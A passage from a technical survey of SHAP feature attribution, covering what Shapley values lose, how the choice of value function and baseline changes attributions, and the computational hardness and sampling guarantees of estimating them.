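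For example, the twins f and g have the same SHAP values at (1,1) but respond differently to changes in each feature. Subtracting the gains of g from those of f leaves 1/4 for each feature alone and 0 for the pair. In this difference game, a feature adds 1/4 if it arrives first and −1/4 if it arrives second, so its average contribution is 0. Adding any multiple of this game to a two-feature game therefore leaves the SHAP values unchanged.

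In this example, information is lost when the Shapley formula turns three gains into two numbers. The four values of v are enough to reconstruct f completely. For instance, f(1,0) is 2 × v({1}) − v({1,2}), which is 1. When features can take many values, some information is already lost in v, because it records only averages.

Other formulas might capture what the Shapley value misses. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber worked out which rules become possible without the efficiency axiom. These rules, called semivalues, also average what a feature adds to coalitions, but they can weight the coalition sizes differently. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every coalition equally.

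According to Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, knowing all the semivalues is equivalent to knowing, for each feature and each size t, the sum of the dividends d(T) over all sets T of size t that contain the feature. The Shapley value of a feature is found by dividing each of its sums by the corresponding t and adding the results.

| Features | Free values of the game | Independent numbers from all semivalues | Numbers from SHAP |
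|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 91 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 381 | 20 |

With two or three features, the semivalues together determine the game. They distinguish f from g because one semivalue is a feature's gain on its own, which is 1/4 for feature 1 in f and 0 in g. With four or more features, some different games have the same values under every semivalue.

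Fried's smallest example corresponds to the model (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), with an instance of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} each have a dividend of +1, while {1,3} and {2,4} each have a dividend of −1. Every feature belongs to one pair of each kind, so its dividends cancel. The SHAP values and all other semivalues are therefore 0, as they would be for a model that always returns 0. But setting features 1 and 2 to 0 raises the output to 1, and setting features 1 and 3 to 0 lowers it to −1.

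Fried attributes this blind spot to equal treatment. If a rule may split each dividend in fixed but unequal proportions, the resulting "weighted Shapley values" for all possible weights together determine the whole game. With weights of 2 to 1, for instance, feature 1 takes two thirds of the interaction in f. The weighted values are then −1/12 and 1/3 for f but still 0 and 1/4 for g. Another option is to keep equal treatment and report interactions among groups of features. Groups of up to half the number of features are enough to recover the whole game, so four features require groups of up to two, and ten require groups of up to five.

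How much this matters for real models is less clear. Fried measured what share of a ten-player game lies in the part that affects semivalues. The share was between 0.90 and 1.00 for most of the classic examples from economics, such as dividing the cost of an airport runway, but 0.089 for random games. Fried expects feature attribution to be closer to the random games, but the test included no trained models. The share for random games also depends on how one measures size, and is 0.64 when measured by dividends.

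### Whether linearity is to blame

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the loss through rankings in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They score a ranking by the area under its insertion curve. For a game, this area is the sum of the values of the coalitions formed by adding players one at a time in ranked order.

Ranking two features by SHAP value always gives the best order, because the difference between their SHAP values equals the difference between their individual gains. With three features, the ranking can fail. Suppose the gains of features 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 1 and add up without interactions. The SHAP values are 3, 2 and 1, and the order 1, 2, 3 is best, with a score of 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. In a second game, the features are worth 3, 4 and 3 on their own, but features 2 and 3 overlap, with a dividend of −4. The SHAP values are again 3, 2 and 1, but the order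 1, 2, 3 scores 3 + 7 + 6 = 16, while 2, 1, 3 scores 4 + 7 + 6 = 17.

Li and colleagues prove that this happens for every game with at least three players. They divide the possible orders into two or more groups. For any game and any of these groups, the game can be altered so that every best order falls in that group while the Shapley values stay the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the Shapley values alone which group contains the best orders.

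They trace the problem to linearity, which is additivity plus the condition that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies each player's value by the same constant. In their view, linearity gives the Shapley value an "excessively large null space". They also found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but when the two games are added together, it is the worst of all 24 orders.

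As an alternative, they propose fitting a simple function to the game, a constant plus one number for each player in the coalition. One version minimizes the largest error on any coalition. This rule isn't linear, but it doesn't distinguish f from g either, because it assigns 0 to feature 1 and 1/4 to feature 2 in both cases. The best fit for f has a constant of 7/8 and an error of 1/8 on every coalition, while the fit for g is perfect.

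Any rule that reduces 1,023 values to ten numbers will give some different games the same numbers, whether or not it is linear, at least if small changes in the game lead only to small changes in the numbers. Linearity explains why games with the same SHAP values can differ by arbitrarily large amounts. But the weighted Shapley values are all linear too, and together they lose no information about the game. The more promising clue is the error of the fit, which is 1/8 for f and 0 for g. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) likewise compute the part of a game that its Shapley values leave out, and suggest using it as a warning against reading too much into those values.

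### Whether additivity means anything for an explanation

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues question additivity for a different reason, arguing that the sum of two games has no particular meaning. They quote a textbook in which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

For models, the sum does sometimes have a meaning. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so with the marginal value function its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is reasonable when the model is a sum, and they show that linear models need it. Without it, a rule could give equal shares to every feature except null players, and a feature with a tiny effect would get the same number as one with a huge effect.

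They complain that SHAP is just as uninformative for models that multiply their features. If a model returns the product of d independent features that each average 0, SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the prediction, f(x)/d, whatever the feature's value. For example, if two features have values 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. But a one-unit increase raises the output by 0.1 if applied to the first feature and by 10 if applied to the second.

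The example is a problem for anyone who reads SHAP values as effects, but additivity doesn't cause it. Every coalition except the full one is worth 0, so this is a single unanimity game, and the other three axioms are enough to force the equal split. The information about the sizes of the two features was lost when the value function averaged over them.

### The case for the axioms

The best reply to these criticisms is that every summary loses information. An average doesn't determine the data either, but people find it useful because they know what it preserves. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) similarly defends axioms because they make explicit what behaviour an attribution method guarantees. SHAP does well by that standard. It preserves the total exactly, and the dividend formula specifies what else goes into each number. Someone who only wants to divide a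 prediction into shares, and who finds the equal split of interactions fair, gets what the theorem guarantees.

But this defence works only if readers know what the numbers preserve. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite a study in which Harmanpreet Kaur and others watched and surveyed data scientists using the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what it shows, yet relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Kumar and colleagues add that there is no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves.

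The uniqueness theorem fixes a single answer once someone has chosen the value function v. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go too far when they call the result meaningless for explanation on the grounds that researchers have used so many different value functions. But the theorem doesn't help anyone choose v, and for the same model, instance and data, two reasonable choices can produce very different SHAP values.

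## The choice of how absent features are filled in

Any proof about SHAP values, including a proof of faithfulness, holds only for the chosen value function. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution.

### Three value functions

Write xₛ for the instance's values on the features in S. Let X be an input drawn at random from the baseline distribution, and let Xᵣ be its values on the remaining features. The three usual definitions are:

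- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ ]
- Single-baseline: v(S) = f(xₛ, bᵣ), where b is one fixed reference input, such as an all-black image

The marginal version copies the instance's values for the features in the coalition into randomly drawn inputs, while the conditional version uses only inputs that already have those values. The single-baseline version needs one run of the model per coalition, and its SHAP values add up to f(x) − f(b), where x is the instance and b is the baseline. Other definitions exist, including one based on logical guarantees, discussed below.

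Merrick and Taly use the example of a moving company to show how much the choice matters. Half of the company's applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who do not, and 10 percent are women who do not. One model recommends every man and another recommends only men who lift well, so both return 1 for a man who lifts well.

| Source of the absent values | "Every man" model: male, lifting | "Men who lift well" model: male, lifting |
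|---|---|---|
| Applicants who match the fixed values (conditional) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| All applicants (marginal) | 0.10, 0 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| All applicants, one feature at a time | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| All possible inputs, weighted equally | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Each row contains the exact Shapley values of a valid game, so each satisfies all of Shapley's axioms. Yet for a model that uses only sex, lifting gets either half the credit or none, depending on the row.

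### A feature that copies another

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reduces the problem to two binary features. The model returns the first one, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) occur. The instance being explained is (1,1).

| | Conditional | Marginal | Single baseline (0,0) |
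|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of feature 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| SHAP value of feature 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional and marginal columns differ only in v({2}). Among inputs with x₂ = 1, x₁ is always 1, so the conditional average is 1. Feature 2 contributes 1/2 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, which averages to 1/4. The marginal value function draws x₁ from all the data even when x₂ is fixed, so the average stays at 1/2 and feature 2 gets 0.

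The marginal version computes these averages by running the model on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur. The conditional version uses only inputs that do occur, but it gives an attribution of 1/4 to a feature the model doesn't use.

Merrick and Taly proved that marginal SHAP values are the average of the single-baseline values, with b drawn from the baseline distribution. In this example, the two baselines are equally likely. With (1,1) as the baseline, there is no gap to divide, so both features get 0. Averaging these values with those in the single-baseline column gives 1/2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, which matches the marginal column.

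In the conditional game, fixing feature 2 raises the average output, so feature 2 is not a null player and the null-player axiom still holds. However, the conditional version violates the requirement that a feature receive 0 if f does not use it. The marginal and single-baseline versions meet this requirement for every model.

The conditional version guarantees that two models get the same SHAP values if they return the same output on every input that can occur. The marginal version doesn't guarantee this. For example, when only (0,0) and (1,1) can occur, a model that returns x₂ always gives the same output as the original model, which returns x₁, but its marginal values are 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/2 and 0.

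No attribution method can have both properties and also satisfy completeness. Each of these two models has a gap of 1/2 to divide between the features at (1,1). If an ignored feature must get 0, the whole 1/2 goes to feature 1 in one model and to feature 2 in the other. But the models agree on all real inputs, so the other property requires the same division for both. The data cannot resolve this conflict, because training could produce either model. This is one reason correlated features also make rankings less reliable across retrained models.

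### The causal argument for the marginal version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function in 2017. Because this function was hard to compute, they assumed that the features were independent and used the marginal value function as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal function, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

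Their argument separates a person's actual features from the numbers that someone enters into a program. Age and years of employment are linked in the world, but a programmer can type in a different age and leave the employment entry alone. The entries are the causes of the output. To find the effect of a cause, one sets it to a value and leaves the other causes as they were. In Judea Pearl's notation for such interventions,

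E[ output | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

which is the marginal value function. The equation requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. The conditional version instead mixes the effect of an entry with what that entry reveals about the others.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by contrast, intervenes on the real-world features, so the attributions depend on why x₂ matches x₁. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, and feature 2 gets 1/4. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ does not affect x₁, and feature 2 gets 0.

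Janzing and colleagues support their case with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four features from smartphone motion data and trained a model to predict one from the other three. They defined the correct attribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average, which is the marginal SHAP value of a linear model. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did, but they had already assumed that marginal values are correct, so the result doesn't support choosing them.

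### The case for realistic inputs

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats v(S) as a guess at f(x) based only on the features in S. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), some researchers have argued that only the conditional average is consistent with the axioms of probability.

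That is correct if an absent feature is one whose value we do not know, but Janzing and colleagues treat it as one that nobody has set. Probability theory applies equally to both situations, so we cannot use the argument to decide which one an explanation should describe.

The experiments of Aas and colleagues are circular in the opposite direction, because they treat the conditional values as the true ones. Their results still show how far apart the two versions can be. In one simulation with ten features, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method. In their model of mortgage default, which has 28 features drawn from customers' bank transactions, the group of features that raised one customer's predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

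Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal attributions rely on unrealistic inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a dataset's third feature is the product of the first two, so fixing those two and drawing the third at random almost always produces an impossible input. Training does little to make a model behave sensibly on such inputs, so marginal attributions may not represent how it behaves on real ones.

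Frye and colleagues tested this on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden yes/no variable. In 1 percent of the points, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. In a good explanation of an outlier, those five features should have the largest SHAP values.

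The marginal version failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often. The marginal calculation pastes values from one point into another, which breaks the pattern that ordinary points follow and so creates outliers. This evidence is stronger than the comparisons above because the correct answer does not come from either formula. However, it concerns a case where an input is unusual precisely because of how its features fit together.

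*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves that if the outputs of two models differ little, on average, over the real data, then so do their conditional SHAP values. The same holds for marginal values only if the outputs are also close on the unrealistic, pasted-together inputs. Otherwise, there may be no limit on how far the marginal values differ. The models x₁ and x₂ in the copied-feature example are a simple case.

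Recent work has not ended the disagreement. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that the marginal and single-baseline versions put too much weight on a model's algebraic form. The paper on the *shapr* software package (2025) argues that outputs for implausible combinations of features have little practical relevance. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also adopts the conditional version, but says the choice "is not a settled matter" and notes that recent releases of Tree SHAP use the marginal version by default.

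### What the conditional version requires

Conditional values depend on the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, which is rarely known. The obvious way to estimate it is to use the training examples that match the instance on the present features. With continuous features, there may be no such examples apart from the instance itself.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider filling in absent features from the data rows that match the present ones, when each of the instance's values is unique in the data. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the instance, so every coalition except the empty one has the value f(x). The first feature added gets the whole difference between f(x) and the empty coalition's value. Each feature comes first in equally many orderings, so all features get equal SHAP values, whatever the model does.

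They demonstrated the problem on a linear model of diabetes that uses only three of its ten features. Adding tiny amounts of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. Most analysts instead fit a second model to estimate the distribution, and its errors carry over into the SHAP values.

The analyst also has to decide which features to list. If we leave feature 2 out of the copied-feature example, the conditional value of feature 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2, although the model is unchanged. The marginal value is 1/2 either way. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures, depending on whether they list a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

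Sundararajan and Najmi report a failure of additivity that seems to have the same cause. They consider one model that returns y², another that returns x, and the sum of the two, at x = 5, y = 5. They explain each separate model with a single feature and the sum with two, and find that the conditional values do not add up. If we include both features every time, y gets about 11.25 in the first model, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the sum, as additivity requires.

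### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal version for explaining what a particular model does, but prefer the conditional one when the model is only a means of learning about the world.

Their first test uses a linear model of loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then set up to ten of them, in ranked order, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was guaranteed because in a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is the amount the output falls when that feature is set to its average. The test still confirms that conditional values can be a poor guide to changing a prediction, since they may highlight features the model doesn't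 use.

For the second test, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values give some of the credit to the dropped genes. But marginal values did about as well once the researchers switched to a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

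The same sharing of credit can look like a mistake in another setting. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index. When they listed body mass index among the features anyway, the conditional method gave it credit. That credit is useful to someone who wants to know which measurements predict death, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which measurements the model uses. It could still alert an auditor to a proxy for an excluded feature.

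Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier's predicted probabilities were perfect, the conditional v(S) would be the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, so the model f would drop out of the formula. They checked this with a random forest that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 separate forests, one for each set of features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional values of the original forest, averaged over the data. An attribution that can be reproduced without the original model is good evidence about the data but weak evidence about how that model reaches its predictions.

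### Choosing what to compare with

The marginal version still requires choosing a baseline distribution. Merrick and Taly treat that choice as part of the question. To explain why an essay received a B+, they would compare it with essays that received an A−, not with every essay submitted.

In one example, a model rejected a loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, whose average risk is 0.14, the explanation attributes 0.10 of the difference to the number of recently opened accounts and 0.00 each to credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income. When the comparison is with accepted applicants, whose average is 0.05, recent accounts get 0.11 and the other three features get 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Both explanations are correct, but the second compares the applicant only with people who got a loan.

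Averaging over a varied baseline distribution can also hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative attributions cancel. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has a marginal SHAP value of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it has the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60 percent of the single-baseline comparisons.

With a single baseline there is nothing to average, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem whose conditions concern f instead of the game. For a given baseline, the single-baseline values are the only attributions that satisfy completeness and five further conditions, apart from some technical ones:

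- A feature that f ignores gets 0.
- The attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions.
- Features that f treats alike get equal shares if their values are equal in both the instance and the baseline.
- Changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, has no effect.
- If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution.

This removes the gap between axioms about games and claims about models, but changing the last condition changes which method is unique. Suppose we require attributions to be proportional to the feature values whenever f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the instance, is then the only method that satisfies the conditions. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1) with a zero baseline, single-baseline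 SHAP gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

The theorem also doesn't specify which baseline to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zeros, means and medians can fundamentally change the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in this freedom. If the baseline has the same age as a rejected loan applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

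### How often SHAP uses impossible inputs

In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) measured how often standard estimates of SHAP values rely on impossible inputs. They used nine datasets, four kinds of model and three estimators, including Kernel SHAP. They counted an input as impossible only if it broke a rule they had extracted from the database, such as that a person's age determines their life stage.

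In an example from Lee and colleagues, a 35-year-old applicant in the "middle" life stage was refused a loan. Kernel SHAP fixes the age at 35, takes the remaining values from a 63-year-old and runs the model on a 35-year-old in the "older" life stage. It ranks life stage first, with a value of 0.23. RelShap allows only inputs that satisfy the rules, so fixing the age also fixes the life stage. Life stage then gets 0 and age ranks first. They computed both sets of values exactly, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

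In datasets whose rules only stated which features determine others, an average of 64–74 percent of coalitions broke at least one rule, depending on the estimator. The range rose to 82–93 percent when Lee and colleagues also traced each row back to its source tables, which revealed further rules. In datasets that also had rules about permitted values and combinations, the range rose from 68–70 percent to 72–76 percent.

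To see whether this affects the explanations, they compared the three top-ranked features before and after excluding impossible inputs. Their measure is 0 if the two lists contain the same features, 0.5 if they share two, and 1 if they share none. It averaged 0.45 when RelShap enforced only the rules about which features determine others, and 0.43 when it enforced everything. On one database, tracing rows to their sources changed nearly all of the top three features for two of the estimators, with scores of 0.91 to 0.96.

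Small random changes can also reorder a ranking, so these shifts should be compared with the paper's benchmark for such changes. The averages of 0.45 and 0.43 exceeded it by only 0.06 and 0.04, and in one configuration the average shift was slightly below it. Impossible inputs are very common in these calculations, but their effect on the top three features is modest on average and large for some datasets.

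Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on a model for which the right answer was known. The model's output depended only on age for every possible input, but it also depended on life stage for impossible inputs. Almost 32 percent of Kernel SHAP's coalitions broke the rule linking the two features, compared with about 5 percent for an estimate of the conditional version and none for RelShap. Only RelShap always gave age the larger attribution. But RelShap depends on having the right rules, and a coincidence in a small dataset can look like a rule.

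Lee and colleagues present RelShap as separate from the choice between the model and the data, since it can restrict any value function. But the restriction has the same drawback as the conditional version. In the copied-feature example, each feature determines the other under the rules. Fixing either one at 1 leaves only the input (1,1), so RelShap would give 1/4 to feature 2, which the model never uses.

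## Proving that the reported numbers are correct

Once an analyst has chosen the model, the instance, the value function and the baseline distribution, every SHAP value is a definite number, so the value a program reports is either correct or incorrect. The obvious way to check it is to run the model on every coalition of features. For n features and a baseline of B rows, this takes B × 2ⁿ runs. With 20 features and 100 rows, that is about 105 million runs, which is feasible for a small model. With 60 features and the same 100 rows, it is about 10²⁰ runs, which would take more than 3,600 years at a billion runs per second.

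### Why there is probably no general shortcut

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values is essentially as hard as computing its average output. Computing the SHAP values is at least as hard because, by completeness, subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the average.

That average can contain the answer to a very hard counting problem. Suppose we want to know how many ways we can split the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into a first and second pile with equal sums. Three yes/no features represent which numbers go in the first pile, and the model returns almost exactly 1 if that pile adds up to more than 3.5 and almost exactly 0 otherwise. A logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, can do this if its weights are large. Three of the eight possible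 first piles add up to more than 3.5, so the average is almost exactly 3/8. By symmetry, three others add up to less than 3, so the remaining two, {3} and {1, 2}, give equal splits.

Nobody knows a fast way to do this count for a long list of numbers. A method is fast here if its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. The count belongs to a class of counting problems called #P ("sharp P"), and a problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for logistic regression. It is also #P-hard for neural networks with S-shaped activations, because a single neuron of this kind is a logistic regression.

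In the other direction, a fast way to compute averages gives a fast way to compute SHAP values. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of a coalition, so it is enough to know the total of v(S) over all coalitions of each size. For the two-feature model f at (1,1), these totals are 3/4 for the empty coalition, 1 + 5/4 = 9/4 for the single features and 1 for the pair. Van den Broeck and colleagues obtain such totals by changing how often each feature matches the instance, from a probability of p to (p + z)/(1 + z). The model's new average, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, equals

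(total for size 0) + z × (total for size 1) + z² × (total for size 2) + …

With z = 1, each feature of f equals 1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. The average output is then 1, and 4 × 1 = 3/4 + 9/4 + 1. Using n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which are enough to solve for all the totals.

A single baseline removes the averaging over data but not the difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results for several kinds of neural network even in this simplest case. NP-hard and coNP-hard problems are also believed to have no fast solution.

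Approximating SHAP values can also be hard. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …". Under widely believed assumptions, no fast randomized algorithm can approximate their SHAP values to within a chosen percentage, even if each bracket has at most two conditions and no condition is negated. Nor can a fast algorithm always tell which of two features has the larger SHAP value. These results don't rule out fast estimates with a fixed absolute error, such as 0.01, but an estimate with that much error may be useless for a SHAP value of 0.0001.

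All of this is about whole families of models as they grow. A particular network may still be easy.

### Models with fast exact algorithms

The link between SHAP values and averages also explains why SHAP values are easy to compute for some models. The average output of a linear model is its output at the average input. In a decision tree, every input follows exactly one path, so the average output can be found by multiplying each path's final number by the probability of following that path, then adding the results. If the features are independent, that probability is a product of one probability per feature. A model that adds the outputs of many trees is also easy, because its average is the sum of the trees' averages.

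The same idea extends to certain Boolean circuits, which compute a yes/no answer with AND, OR and NOT gates. Arenas and colleagues give a fast algorithm for circuits in which the branches feeding an AND gate use different features, so their probabilities multiply, and the branches feeding an OR gate are never true together, so their probabilities add. If a circuit lacks either property, the problem becomes #P-hard again.

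Small differences between models can determine whether SHAP values are fast to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and their co-authors show that marginal SHAP values are fast to compute for a sum of trees but hard for an ensemble that takes a majority vote, because a vote is not a sum. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, by Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), finds a similar divide among binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The computation is fast if the number of neurons per layer is fixed, however many layers there are, but fixing the number of layers instead does not make it fast.

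The difficulty of computing exact SHAP values also depends on the value function. When the baseline distribution is a dataset, conditional SHAP values are #P-hard to compute even for a model that returns one of its features, because each coalition selects its own set of matching rows. Marginal values for the same model are trivial to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no fix could make Tree SHAP compute exact conditional values quickly. The original version of Tree SHAP computes exact values only for the game defined by the weights it gives to a tree's branches.

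### How many samples a guarantee needs

For other models, most programs estimate SHAP values by sampling. Each draw in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's procedure picks a random feature order and a random baseline row, then computes the difference X between two model outputs. The expected value of X is the SHAP value φ. If the model returns a probability, X lies between −1 and 1.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average of m independent draws is likely to be from φ. For any t > 0,

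P(average − φ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tmε) × ( E[ e^(t(X − φ)) ] )^m

If X lies in a range of width R, the expectation on the right is at most e^(t²R²/8). Choosing t = 4ε/R² makes the bound as small as possible, and doubling it covers errors in both directions:

P(|average − φ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²/R²)

Here R = 2. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, we set ε = 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. This gives m ≥ 2 ln(40)/0.01², or about 74,000 sampled orders per feature, each needing two runs of the model. An error of at most 0.001 would take about 7.4 million sampled orders per feature.

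To cover 20 features with the same confidence, we divide the allowed 5 percent among them, which raises the number of orders to about 134,000. A program can reuse each order for every feature by adding the features one at a time, which takes 21 runs per order and 2.8 million in total. Enumeration with a single baseline needs only 1.05 million runs and has no error, so it is the better choice in that case. With 100 baseline rows, enumeration needs 105 million runs, while sampling still needs 2.8 million. Extra features add little to the number of orders, which is about 166,000 for 100 features.

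Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds even for the worst distribution in the range. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual normal approximation suggests that about 400 draws are enough for one feature. This is only an estimate, because the standard deviation has to come from the data and the approximation may be poor. Hoeffding's bound requires independent draws and a known range, and a model that predicts house prices may not have a known range.

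Even a valid guarantee on each estimate may leave the ranking of features uncertain. If each estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, two features are certain to be in the right order only if their estimates differ by more than 0.02.

### Leverage SHAP

Kernel SHAP's regression uses each model run for all the features. With every coalition included, the Shapley values are exactly the numbers φ₁, …, φₙ that minimize

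Σ w(|S|) × ( sum of φᵢ over i in S − [v(S) − v(none)] )²

among all lists that add up to v(all) − v(none). The outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and full ones. The weight is w(s) = 1/[C(n,s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights.

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), Musco and Witter change the sampling probabilities. They use leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression. Computing these scores normally requires going through all 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions, but they prove that here the score of a coalition of size s is 1/C(n,s). Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. Kernel SHAP picks very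 small and very large coalitions more often.

They prove that with probability 1 − δ, the sum above is at most 1 + ε times its minimum. The number of coalitions this requires grows in proportion to n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ). This guarantee is about how well the numbers fit the game, so Musco and Witter also derive a bound on the error in the SHAP values:

(sum of squared errors) ≤ ε × γ × (sum of squared SHAP values)

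The factor γ measures how much of the game the best fit misses relative to how much it captures. It is 0 for g, which depends only on feature 2, because a sum of one number per feature reproduces that game exactly. For f, the interaction raises γ to 4, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

Unlike Hoeffding's bound, this one does not require a range for the contributions. But γ depends on the true SHAP values, so a user cannot normally calculate it, and the theorem does not give the constant needed to convert the growth rate into a number of runs. The bound also covers the list as a whole, so the estimate for a feature with a small SHAP value can have a large relative error, or the wrong sign, even when the bound holds.

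Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets, using tree models so that Tree SHAP could compute the exact SHAP values for comparison. On average, the method's error was half that of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP. On the largest dataset, with ten sampled coalitions per feature, its mean squared error was 1.4 percent of the sum of squared SHAP values, compared with 2.3 percent for the library. Taking the square root gives an error of about 12 percent of the overall size of the SHAP values. The released program fixes the number of coalitions of each size, so the proof does not strictly apply to it, although Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds. Others have since proved accuracy bounds for Kernel SHAP itself.

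### Verified SHAP

Sampling always leaves some chance of a large error. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) instead compute lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain the SHAP value, and tighten them until they meet. They use neural network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region.

To find the SHAP value of feature i, the algorithm sorts the coalitions of the other features into branches. A branch contains every coalition that includes certain features and excludes certain others, while the remaining features are undecided. The algorithm starts with one branch, in which all features are undecided. It splits a branch by choosing an undecided feature and separating the coalitions that include it from those that exclude it.

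The algorithm then needs limits on the contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) that hold for every coalition S in a branch. It gives each feature a switch, which is 1 for the instance's value and 0 for the baseline's. The switches of decided features are fixed, and those of undecided features can take any value from 0 to 1. This range includes mixtures that match no real coalition, so the limits may be looser, but they still hold for every coalition in the branch.

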